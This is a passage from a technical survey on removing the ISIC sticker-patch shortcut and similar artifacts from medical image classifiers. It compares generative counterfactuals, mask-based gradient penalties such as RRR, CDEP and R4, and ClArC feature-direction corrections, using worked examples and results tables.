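A generator can avoid this problem if it has learned the missing combination from other data. Xing and colleagues trained RadCF on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and then adapted it to CXR-14. Adapted with only 5% of the CXR-14 images, it changed the view about as reliably as when adapted with all of them. A generator trained from scratch on the same 5% succeeded 68.4% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the adapted one.

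Xing and colleagues used the generator to correct a classifier's use of the X-ray view as a shortcut for diagnosis. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down, with the beam passing from front to back. Xing and colleagues strengthened this link between fluid and view in the training data, then measured how often the classifier changed its diagnosis when the generator changed only the view. With the strongest link, the diagnosis changed for 59.3% of images. Adding generated images with the opposite view to the training set reduced this to 11.5%, about the same as for a classifier trained without the link. Duplicating real images of the rare combinations of diagnosis and view worked less well.

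That comparison suggests the rare groups were small, not empty, since an empty group has no images to duplicate. But the generator could have learned the combinations from CheXpert, which almost certainly includes both views with and without fluid. A comparable generator for ISIC would need images from another source that show melanomas beside patches, or at least beside similar stickers.

The X-ray results also allow a rough check of whether the disease stays the same when the generator changes something else. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to evaluate the generated images. When RadCF changed the view, the classifiers detected the new view in 99.6% of images but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Classifier errors explain some of the mismatches, but the classifiers detected the original fluid status in 82.7% of images when the generator changed only the patient's age.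 Changing the view may therefore have added or removed signs of disease in some images, which would make their labels wrong.

Changing the disease was harder than changing the view. The classifiers confirmed the requested fluid status in only 65.9% of images. This suggests that it is better to start with an image of the right diagnosis and change the artifact.

Medical devices are closer to the ISIC patches because they take up only part of the image. Xing and colleagues adapted RadCF to BRAX, another X-ray collection, and used it to add or remove devices such as tubes. A classifier detected the requested change in 72.9% of images. *PRISM* (2025) removes devices with a diffusion model that follows written instructions. Its original classifier still detected devices after the generator had erased them, probably because devices often occur together with fluid around the lungs. After it was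 retrained with generated images, the classifier no longer detected the erased devices. The comparison relies on example images, so it does not show how much diagnosis improved.

Xing and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the image and the attributes that the generator controls. In ISIC, the SONIC images break this assumption if the records given to the generator include only diagnosis and patch. The generator could then learn to associate patches with children's moles, a particular camera and a smaller scale. A melanoma generated with a patch might acquire some of these features, including features of a harmless mole.

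### Generated skin images

Skin image generators are mostly built to add variety or balance, and there appears to be no published test of using one to fill the ISIC gap. Their methods could be adapted to combine real lesions with new backgrounds, or to change the lesion and keep its surroundings.

*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión, 2026) applies the first approach to ordinary skin photographs. The method uses a diffusion model to erase the lesion and any markers from a photograph, then places lesions from other photographs on the resulting healthy skin. From 656 photographs, it produced 309 images of healthy skin and 80,427 new combinations of lesion and background. If both diagnoses appear on the same backgrounds in equal proportions, the background no longer predicts the diagnosis. Because every lesion has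 been transplanted, traces of editing should not reveal the diagnosis either, an advantage over pasting patches only onto melanomas. However, the 80,427 images contain no more distinct malignant lesions than the 171 original malignant photographs.

*Doctor Approved* (2025) describes the second approach. A diffusion model, fine-tuned with feedback based on expert judgement, turns a photograph of one skin disease into an image of another. One aim is to stop a classifier from associating diseases with particular parts of the body. Applied to SONIC, the same method could turn a child's mole beside a patch into a melanoma beside the same patch. This would preserve the SONIC camera and scale, so it could address cues that pasting does not remove. But the label would come from the generator's instruction, and no laboratory could confirm it. If the generated melanoma still looked like a mole, the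 image would train the classifier to label moles as malignant.

Generated lesions can look realistic but lack the right medical detail. In *Prompting Medical Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Diagnosis Bias* (2025), the generated dermoscopic images closely matched the overall distribution of real ISIC images. The researchers trained a classifier only on generated images, balanced across patient attributes. It had better recall and F1 than a classifier trained on real images, but its AUC was only 0.527, barely above guessing. The higher recall may mean only that it predicted disease more often. Mixing generated images with real ones is safer, but *Doctor Approved* reports that the proportion of generated images in each training batch significantly affected accuracy on real test images. ISIC has no real melanomas beside patches, so researchers would have to choose that proportion without being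 able to test it on such images.

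## Penalising the model for using the artifact region

Researchers can also leave the images unchanged and modify the training loss. They mark the pixels of each patch with a mask and penalise the network when its output depends on those pixels. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2023, and the ISIC patches soon became one of their standard tests.

### What a mask adds to the labels

In the three-number model, z = w·s + v·a + b, the ISIC labels can only push v down. A mask identifies which part of the input is the patch, so a researcher can penalise v directly. The mild penalty of 0.005·v² in the earlier example left v at −1.37. A penalty of 0.5·v² brings v to about −0.05, and a melanoma with a logit of 2 then keeps its probability of 0.88 when a patch is present. Without a mask, the researcher would have to penalise all parameters this strongly, including w, and the model would also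 respond less to the lesion.

The mask adds the medical knowledge that a sticker is irrelevant to the diagnosis. This can separate two cues even in a fully confounded dataset. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made images of 5×5 pixels in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule classified every image correctly, and the network always learned the corner rule. When masks marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included images with masks.

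### Penalising gradients: RRR

The method that Ross and colleagues introduced, right for the right reasons (RRR), uses input gradients. The input gradient at a pixel is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel, so it measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change there. The loss is

L = Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise, p_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and θⱼ are the network's parameters. The first sum is the ordinary loss. The λ₁ term penalises gradients inside the mask, and the λ₂ term penalises large parameters. Ross and colleagues recommend a λ₁ that gives the first two terms similar sizes, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments. An image without a mask adds nothing to the λ₁ term.

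They found that log probabilities worked better than probabilities, and the two-class case suggests why. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. If a patch has brought p down to 0.0025, this factor is also about 0.0025, so the penalty almost disappears where the shortcut is strongest. For the summed log probabilities, the factor is 1 − 2p, which is close to 1 for the same image.

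RRR does not require large gradients on the lesion, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The penalty is also soft, so it tolerates small errors in the masks.

### Penalising contributions: CDEP

Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with an estimate of how much the whole masked region contributes to the output. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), splits the values in every layer into a part β that comes from the masked pixels and a part γ that comes from everything else. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) set out the rules in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. A layer with weights W and bias b divides the bias in proportion to the two inputs:

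βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

γᵢ = Wγᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wγᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

After the last layer, β and γ add up to the network's logits. CDEP then compares β with a target t that the researcher chooses, which is zero for a patch:

L = Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖β(xₙ, Sₙ) − tₙ‖₁

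Here Sₙ is the masked region of image n, and the double bars with subscript 1 add up absolute values.

Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the patch and 2 from the lesion, and its bias is 0.5. The rules give β = 3.3 and γ = 2.2, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. If the patch contributes −3 instead, β is −2.7 and the total is −0.5, so the ReLU sets both parts to zero. The patch has reduced the neuron's output from 2.5 to zero, but β is also zero after this layer, so the patch appears to have had no effect. If the neuron detects signs of malignancy, this reduction could hide a melanoma, and CDEP can fail to penalise it.

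CDEP's main practical advantage is that it uses the network's normal forward pass, so researchers can freeze the early layers and train only the last ones with little computation. RRR has to differentiate a gradient, which takes more memory. But for a small network trained from scratch on digits, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per epoch, compared with 11.2 for RRR and 4.7 for ordinary training.

On ISIC, Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of a pretrained VGG16 and averaged three runs:

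| Training | AUC, patch-free images | F1, patch-free images | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP's gain is consistent but small, and deleting the images with patches already gave a patch-free AUC of 0.88. Rieger and colleagues conclude from the RRR row that penalising gradients impedes learning. But in their RRR run, memory limits forced them to use batches of 16 images, higher learning rates made the loss break down, and they could not search widely for better settings. The poor result may reflect bad settings more than a flaw in the method.

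### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A gradient describes only tiny changes, while a patch changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. Suppose that a in the small model can take values between 0 (no patch) and 1 (a full patch), and that a network has learned the curved function

z = w·s + b − 5·(3a² − 2a³)

The derivative with respect to a is −30·a·(1 − a). It is zero at a = 0 and a = 1, where all the training images lie, so a gradient penalty on those images is also zero. But the logit still falls by 5 between these two values, so adding a full patch can reduce a melanoma's predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.05.

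Heo and colleagues made this objection in 2023 and demonstrated it with points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. A network trained with the gradient penalty had a decision boundary that ran vertically near each training point, as it should, but curved in between. The boundary became straight only when they also added a strong penalty on large parameters. They proved a related result for Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose smoothness depends on a length scale. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, changing the irrelevant feature can change the output substantially unless the function is very smooth.

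Strong smoothing also makes the network respond less to the lesion. Heo and colleagues saw signs of this in a test that placed digits beside a misleading second image. The gradient penalty reduced the typical gradient in the misleading half to 0.0023, compared with 6.7 for IBP-Ex, one of their own methods. But the ratio of that gradient to the one in the useful half was higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.05, because the penalty had also suppressed the network's response to the digits.

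### Training on altered patches

Heo and colleagues proposed changing the masked pixels during training and requiring the network to classify the altered image correctly:

L = Σₙ [ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) ]

The maximum runs over all changes ε of at most κ per pixel. The mask mₙ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only the patch changes. The factor α sets the weight of the altered images.

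Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues approximated it in two ways. PGD-Ex searches for the most harmful change with projected gradient descent. It takes seven steps that each increase the loss, trimming the changes back to the limit κ after each one, but it can miss the worst case. IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take if the masked pixels varied freely within the limit. Training then uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest for the wrong one. This covers every allowed change, but they recommend it only for small networks because it scales poorly.

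Perturbation training becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each equal to the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of K/(K + D), which is 0.1 when K = 10 and D = 90. They therefore also combined perturbation training with the gradient penalty.

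The ISIC data provide another reason to combine them. The perturbation loss allows the prediction to change as long as it stays correct, and every lesion beside a patch is benign. Suppose the changes can at most erase the patch, so that a ranges from 1 to 0 in the original three-number model. If v is negative, the worst case for a benign lesion is a = 0, where v has no effect on the loss. The perturbation term then usefully forces the model to recognise the mole without help from the patch. But it does not push v back up, and the ordinary loss keeps pushing v down. Larger changes, to colours even less like a patch than skin is, can push v back up. The gradient penalty does so however large the changes are, because it penalises v whatever its sign.

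### Results on the three ISIC groups

Heo and colleagues compared these methods on ISIC with the same small network they used for Group DRO. The table gives mean accuracies (%) over three runs, with standard deviations for the worst group. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average of the two patch-free groups.

| Training | Benign without patch | Benign with patch | Malignant | Worst group | Patch-free average |
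|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 ± 3.0 | 67.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 68.1 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 67.8 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 70.0 |

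PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11.6 points, which is large compared with the standard deviations. But sensitivity fell from 79.6% to 70.4%, so the model missed about 9 more of every 100 cancers, while it raised fewer false alarms on patch-free lesions. The patch-free average rose by only 2.2 points, and it fell for CDEP and for the gradient penalty alone. Much of the worst-group improvement therefore resembles the effect of a higher threshold, as it did for Group DRO in the same study. The best method also took seven times as long to train as ERM.

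Accuracy on benign lesions with patches stayed near 99% for every method with masks. That figure cannot show whether the networks ignored the patch, so Heo and colleagues filled the patches in these images with a plain, skin-like colour and tested three of the networks again:

| Training | Original images | Patch filled in |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 |
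| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 |

A network that ignored the patch would have classified nearly all of these lesions as before. The PGD-Ex network lost 37 points on average, more than the 21 points that an ordinary VGG16 lost when Nauta and colleagues painted over patches. The two tests used different networks and fillings, and the plain colour may have been unfamiliar to the network. Heo and colleagues report no ERM result for this test, so it does not show how much the training helped, but the drop suggests that the network still depended substantially on the patch.

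### Why CDEP does better in one paper than in the other

CDEP clearly beats RRR in Rieger and colleagues' experiment but performs about as well as the gradient penalty in Heo and colleagues'. Heo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: the large difference between the networks and the choice of measures. Rieger and colleagues started from a VGG16 pretrained on everyday photographs, while Heo and colleagues trained four convolutional layers and three further layers from scratch. Worst-group accuracy, unlike AUC, changes when a method makes the network more or less inclined to predict cancer.

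The RRR baseline probably matters just as much. Heo and colleagues could tune both λ and the penalty on large parameters, which the gradient penalty particularly needs. Rieger and colleagues had little room to tune RRR. CDEP looks similar in the two papers when compared only with ordinary training, and brings little or no improvement in telling benign from malignant lesions without patches.

### Later comparisons

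*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on images from ISIC 2019. None improved test accuracy, which was 88.4% for ordinary training, 88.1% for RRR and 87.9% for CDEP. But accuracy is a poor measure of success if the test set has the same gap as the training set.

They also measured how strongly three kinds of heatmap highlighted the patch. One kind shows input gradients. Grad-CAM uses the activity of a late layer, and LIME hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. Lower scores (%) mean less emphasis on the patch:

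| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| CDEP | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |

RRR halved the score for input gradients, which it penalises, but barely changed the LIME score. CDEP almost removed the patch from the Grad-CAM maps, but its LIME score rose. Clean heatmaps, including the Grad-CAM images that Rieger and colleagues present for CDEP, are therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the patch.

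In another of their tests, on digits with a misleading grey square in the corner, CDEP raised accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary masks. RRR raised it by 19.9 and 3.3 points respectively. CDEP may therefore have helped mainly by restraining the network in general, rather than by using the information in the mask. Nobody appears to have repeated this check with the ISIC patches, although it would require only shuffled masks.

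The 2025 paper *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* responds to the local-gradient objection with a method called R4. It penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a distance δ of the training image, as long as only masked pixels change:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ δ

In the curved example above, the gradient is zero at a = 1 but −7.5 at a = 0.5, so a search that reached halfway to the patch-free image would find it. If the gradient is small along the whole path between two images, the output cannot change much between them. The paper tests three approximations of the maximum: random sampling, an adversarial search, and interval bounds that can only overestimate it. These are the results on ISIC (%):

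| Training | Worst group | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 82.0 |
| RRR | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 72.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 82.8 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 83.3 |
| R4, random sampling | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 87.3 |
| R4, adversarial search | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 85.7 |
| R4, interval bounds | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 85.4 |

Random sampling did best, and its higher average suggests that it did more than trade missed cancers for false alarms. But it gives the weakest guarantee of the three, so the theory does not explain the ranking. The paper also compares how much gradients can vary inside and outside the mask. On ISIC this ratio fell only from 0.93 with ERM to 0.84 with interval bounds. On DecoyDERM, whose test images break the link between patch colour and diagnosis, it fell from 0.85 to 0.003, and worst-group accuracy rose from 48.4% to 78.1%. That gain is better evidence than any ISIC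 score that the model relies less on the artifact. However, DecoyDERM supplies masks for every diagnosis, which ISIC cannot do.

### Imperfect masks and cues outside them

All these methods depend on someone having located the artifact, but missing masks harm them less than they harm inpainting. In the small model, leaving out a tenth of the masks weakens the penalty by a tenth and moves v only from −0.047 to −0.052, whereas painting over nine patches in ten leaves about a quarter of the shortcut. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* supports this with experiments on artificial patches, in which R4 with interval bounds kept its accuracy on digits when most masks were missing. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they also penalised useful parts of the image, while masks that were too small did little. Enlarging a patch mask by a few pixels is sensible before inpainting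 but risky with a penalty if the patch touches the lesion.

With the masks that Wegley and colleagues released in November 2026, researchers can try these penalties on other artifacts in ISIC 2019. Dark corners and ink each have their own mask file, but rulers share one with hair. A penalty based on the shared file would also apply to lesion pixels under any hair it marks.

A model penalised for using one artifact can still use others. Rieger and colleagues estimated that about 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones contain a ruler, and their network still used rulers after CDEP had reduced its attention to patches. Friedrich and colleagues show a heatmap in which a network trained with RRR focused on the dark corners of an image instead of the patch. The SONIC camera and the smaller scale of the children's moles have no outline to mark.

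### Every mask lies on a benign image

In the three-number model, the patch adds the same amount v to every logit, so removing the patch's effect on moles also removes it on melanomas. A deep network could instead learn to lower the score only when a patch lies beside a suspicious-looking lesion. Since the children's moles in SONIC rarely look suspicious, such a network would receive almost no penalty from RRR, CDEP, perturbation training or R4, and it would still miss melanomas beside patches.

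Researchers could test for this with pasted patches, but neither Rieger and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues tried it. Pasting would also help in training, because the exact mask of a pasted patch is known. Applying the gradient penalty to melanomas with pasted patches would extend the constraint to the group where it is needed.

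## Removing the artifact signal from the model's internal features

A patch in an image produces a signal in the network's internal activations. Researchers can find this signal by knowing only which images contain a patch, so they don't need masks that outline each one. They can then delete the signal, train the later layers to ignore it, or train the earlier layers to stop producing it. The same approach applies to artifacts that have no outline, such as a colour cast.

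### An artifact as a direction

A layer of a network turns an image x into a list of numbers, its activations a(x), which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. If a patch changes each entry by a similar amount whatever the lesion looks like, adding a patch always moves the point in roughly the same direction. A concept activation vector is an estimate of that direction.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, built a family of correction methods on such directions and named it Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Their simplest estimate is a difference between two averages within one class. For ISIC it would be

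h = (mean of a(x) over benign images with a patch) − (mean of a(x) over benign images without a patch)

Comparing all images with a patch to all images without one would mix the patch with the disease. In the counts of Nauta and colleagues, every image with a patch is benign, but 19.5% of those without a patch are malignant. Let p be the average shift that a patch causes and d the average difference between malignant and benign lesions. The comparison across classes then gives

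h = p − 0.195 · d

Suppose p has length 1, d has length 3, and the two are perpendicular. The estimate is then tilted about 30 degrees away from p. Deleting the estimated direction would leave half of the patch's shift in place and shorten the difference between the diagnoses by 14%.

The comparison within one class is possible because ISIC has benign images both with and without patches. In a fully confounded dataset, where every benign image has a patch and no malignant one does, the only available comparison gives p − d, and no calculation on those activations can separate p from d.

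### Averages or classifier weights

Researchers have usually instead trained a linear classifier, often a support vector machine (SVM), to tell activations with the artifact from activations without it, and used its weights as the direction h. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that these weights can point the wrong way because the classifier is trained to detect the artifact, so it also uses neurons that help cancel noise.

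In an example with two neurons, a patch raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true patch direction is (1, 0). Image brightness, which is unrelated to patches, shifts both neurons by the same amount, with a variance of 0.5, and each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The best linear detector subtracts most of the second neuron from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights are proportional to (1, −0.83). These weights detect patches well, but removing their direction from the features is a poor way to remove the patch signal because it is about 40 degrees from the true patch direction.

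Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression. They predict the activations from the artifact label t, which gives

h = cov[a, t] / var(t)

For a label with two values, this is the difference between the two averages. Noise that is independent of the label cancels out as the number of images grows.

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of estimate of the artifact direction by inserting artifacts into images and measuring how each image's activations changed. In a VGG-16, the average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the covariance estimate and below 0.6 with the classifier weights. Heatmaps of the two estimates looked equally convincing on the images with inserted artifacts, so a heatmap that highlights the artifact does not establish that the direction is right.

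### Projecting the direction out

The cheapest correction, projective ClArC or P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that resets the activations along h to the average for images without the artifact:

a′ = a − h(h·a) + h(h·z)

Here h has length 1 and z is the mean activation of the images without the artifact. If patches raise the value along h from 2 to 7, the step changes it back to 2 and leaves the components perpendicular to h unchanged.

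The method assumes that images without a patch hardly vary along h. If a patch-free melanoma has a value of 4 because its pigment affects some of the same neurons, the step changes that value to 2 as well, removing evidence of cancer. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) calls such losses "collateral damage" and reports that P-ClArC harms predictions on clean images. The reactive version, R-ClArC, projects only when an image meets a chosen condition, and does better on clean images.

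For ISIC, the correction could apply only when a separate detector finds a patch. Patches are easy to detect, so nearly all patch-free images would stay unchanged. An image of a melanoma beside a patch would still lose any evidence of melanoma that lies along h, and if the detector missed the patch, the model could still use the shortcut in full.

### Adding the direction during training

Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) does the opposite, setting the value along h to the average for images *with* the artifact. It then continues training the later layers, keeping the earlier ones frozen so that h still represents the artifact. For a melanoma, this produces activations similar to those of a melanoma beside a patch, so the method fills the empty group with altered activations instead of new images.

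The result depends on the share of each class that receives the direction, as it does with pasted patches. If training adds the direction to a random half of all images, about 73% of benign images and 50% of malignant ones have a patch or its imitation. In the three-number model described earlier, the best value of v is about −1.0, so a patch lowers the predicted probability for a melanoma with a logit of 2 from 0.88 to 0.73. Anders and colleagues also describe balancing the artifact between classes. In ISIC, that would mean adding the direction to 46.5% of malignant images and to no benign ones, which brings v to zero.

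However, a single vector only roughly imitates a patch, because real patches differ in colour, size and position. The later layers may learn to distinguish the activations of real patches from the added vector. In one of Anders and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, A-ClArC failed to stop the network from using a coloured pattern. They suggest the pattern may have varied too much between images for one direction to capture it.

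### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Dreyer and colleagues added a third method, right-reason ClArC or RR-ClArC. It resembles RRR, but it penalises the gradient along one direction in a layer instead of the gradient at masked pixels:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · (∇ₐ f(x) · h)²

The method takes the gradient with respect to the activations and again trains only the layers after them. In the three-number model, where the patch has its own input, the added term is λ·v².

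When a model has several outputs, penalising the gradient of their sum would miss a patch that raises the benign output by 2 and lowers the malignant output by 2, because the changes cancel. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each output by a randomly chosen 1 or −1 before adding them. They can also restrict the penalty to one class. In a test on photographs, they stopped a network from using a timestamp to recognise tench, a kind of fish, without making it worse at recognising digital clocks.

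RR-ClArC has an advantage over masks when a group is empty. A mask penalty applies only to images that contain a patch, and in ISIC these are all benign. The direction h does not depend on any particular image, so RR-ClArC's penalty can also apply to melanomas without a patch and discourage the network from responding to a patch in melanoma images.

A gradient still describes only the effect of tiny changes, but this limitation matters less near the end of a network. In a ResNet-18, little more than averaging and one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, and the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. The method increased the training time of a VGG-16 by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

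### The first ISIC test

Anders and colleagues tested projection on a VGG-16 they fine-tuned on ISIC 2019, where the patches occur only with ordinary moles. They used SVM weights as the direction and tried projection at the input, layer 4 and layer 10. They added the direction to the activations of every training image, then projected it out. The table gives average predicted probabilities.

| Depth | Predicted class | Original | Direction added | Added, then projected out |
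|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | True diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Ordinary mole | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Layer 4 | True diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Layer 4 | Ordinary mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Layer 10 | True diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Layer 10 | Ordinary mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the direction at layers 4 and 10 made the network classify almost every image as an ordinary mole, so the network links the direction to moles. Adding it at the input only disrupted the network's predictions, probably because raw pixels have no consistent direction for an object whose colour and position vary between images.

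The recovery in the last column is weaker evidence because the test is circular. Projection deletes everything along h, including any h the researchers have just added, and would do so even if h had nothing to do with patches. The recovery does show that this network lost little from the projection at layers 4 and 10, at least on its own training images.

The true-diagnosis rows also seem to use a different average from the others. About half of the images must show ordinary moles, so a network that predicted "mole" with a probability of 0.94 for every image would assign the true diagnosis an average probability of nearly 0.5, not 0.11. Anders and colleagues may have given each diagnosis equal weight in those rows.

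They recognised the circularity and used heatmaps to check what the direction represented. At layer 4 the heatmaps partly covered the moles themselves, while at layer 10 they closely matched the patches in the three images shown, all of benign moles. The experiment did not include a melanoma with a real or pasted patch.

### Tests with inserted artifacts

Dreyer and colleagues avoided the circularity by inserting an artifact into the images. They hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, a change that people can hardly see. In the ISIC 2019 training data, they did this for only one diagnosis, so every other diagnosis had an empty artifact group. For testing, they inserted the artifact into every image. The table gives accuracies (%) on clean test images and then on images with the artifact.

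| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 34.9 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 62.9 |
| RRR | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 83.1 / 68.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 / 49.0 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 77.7 / 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC did best on images with the artifact in all three networks, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 6 points. Even with RR-ClArC, the VGG-16 lost 17 points when the artifact was present. P-ClArC helped the VGG-16 but reduced the EfficientNet's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Deleting a direction without retraining, as P-ClArC does, is therefore risky unless researchers check accuracy on clean images afterwards. RRR was at a disadvantage because a hidden message covers the whole image, so RRR's mask did too.

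RR-ClArC also did better than P-ClArC on average in the later comparison by Delzer and Bender.

How well the RR-ClArC penalty works can depend on how the direction h is estimated. Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into 1% of the melanomas in ISIC 2019 and into no other images, then tested on images that all had the timestamp. The uncorrected VGG-16 had an accuracy of 28%. With SVM weights as the direction, RR-ClArC raised this to 36%. With the difference of averages, it raised it to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%.

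### Tests with the real patches

A hidden message or a timestamp is an easier target than the ISIC patches, because the researchers add it to images that are otherwise like the rest of their class. Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks for the real patches. They cut patches out of ISIC images with automatically estimated masks and pasted them onto all test images. These are the accuracies (%) before and after RR-ClArC with the difference of averages:

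| Network and artifact | Clean, before | Clean, after | With artifact, before | With artifact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 84 | 76 | 54 | 73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 87 | 86 | 55 | 61 |
| ResNet-18, patch | 84 | 83 | 79 | 79 |
| EfficientNet-B0, patch | 87 | 84 | 82 | 79 |

The correction did not improve accuracy on images with pasted patches, and it lowered the EfficientNet's accuracy by 3 points on both kinds of image. Pahde and colleagues suggest this is because the patches had little effect on these networks to begin with, lowering accuracy by only 5 points before the correction. They add that the estimated masks are error-prone.

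Overall accuracy can hide the most important failure, though, which is mistaking melanomas for moles when a patch appears. About half of the images show ordinary moles, and a network that associates patches with moles is more likely to classify those correctly when a patch is present. That gain would offset some of even a large loss of accuracy on melanomas, and averaging in the other diagnoses would make the loss look smaller still. Accuracy on melanomas alone would have been a much better test.

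The VGG-16 results are more encouraging. Correction reduced the average share of heatmap relevance on the patch from 51% to 31%, compared with 46% when the direction came from SVM weights. But 31% is still a large share for a sticker, and even clean heatmaps are only weak evidence that a model ignores the patch.

### Adversarial unlearning

ClArC leaves the layers that detect the patch as they are. Adversarial unlearning changes them. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to read the artifact from the network's features, and training changes the earlier layers to make it fail:

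- The adversary minimises its own loss, L_artifact.
- The diagnostic layers minimise the ordinary loss, L_diagnosis.
- The layers that produce the features minimise L_diagnosis − λ · L_artifact.

Training reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the earlier layers. If it succeeds, the features no longer indicate whether an image has a patch.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried a version called Learning Not To Learn (LNTL), with one adversary for each of their seven artifacts. They trained a network for 100 epochs on the diagnosis alone, then another 100 with the adversaries, using λ = 0.3. They compared it with background normalisation, a simpler method that replaces everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The main test was an early trap set, in which most links between artifact and diagnosis are reversed between training and testing. They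 also tested on dermoscopic images and ordinary clinical photographs from the Atlas. The table gives AUCs over five splits of the data.

| Network | Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.447 ± 0.015 | 0.722 ± 0.021 | 0.658 ± 0.012 |
| ResNet-18 | Background normalised | 0.624 ± 0.033 | 0.705 ± 0.010 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | LNTL | 0.514 ± 0.017 | 0.760 ± 0.009 | 0.682 ± 0.024 |
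| Inception-v4 | Ordinary | 0.526 ± 0.018 | 0.785 ± 0.016 | 0.634 ± 0.011 |
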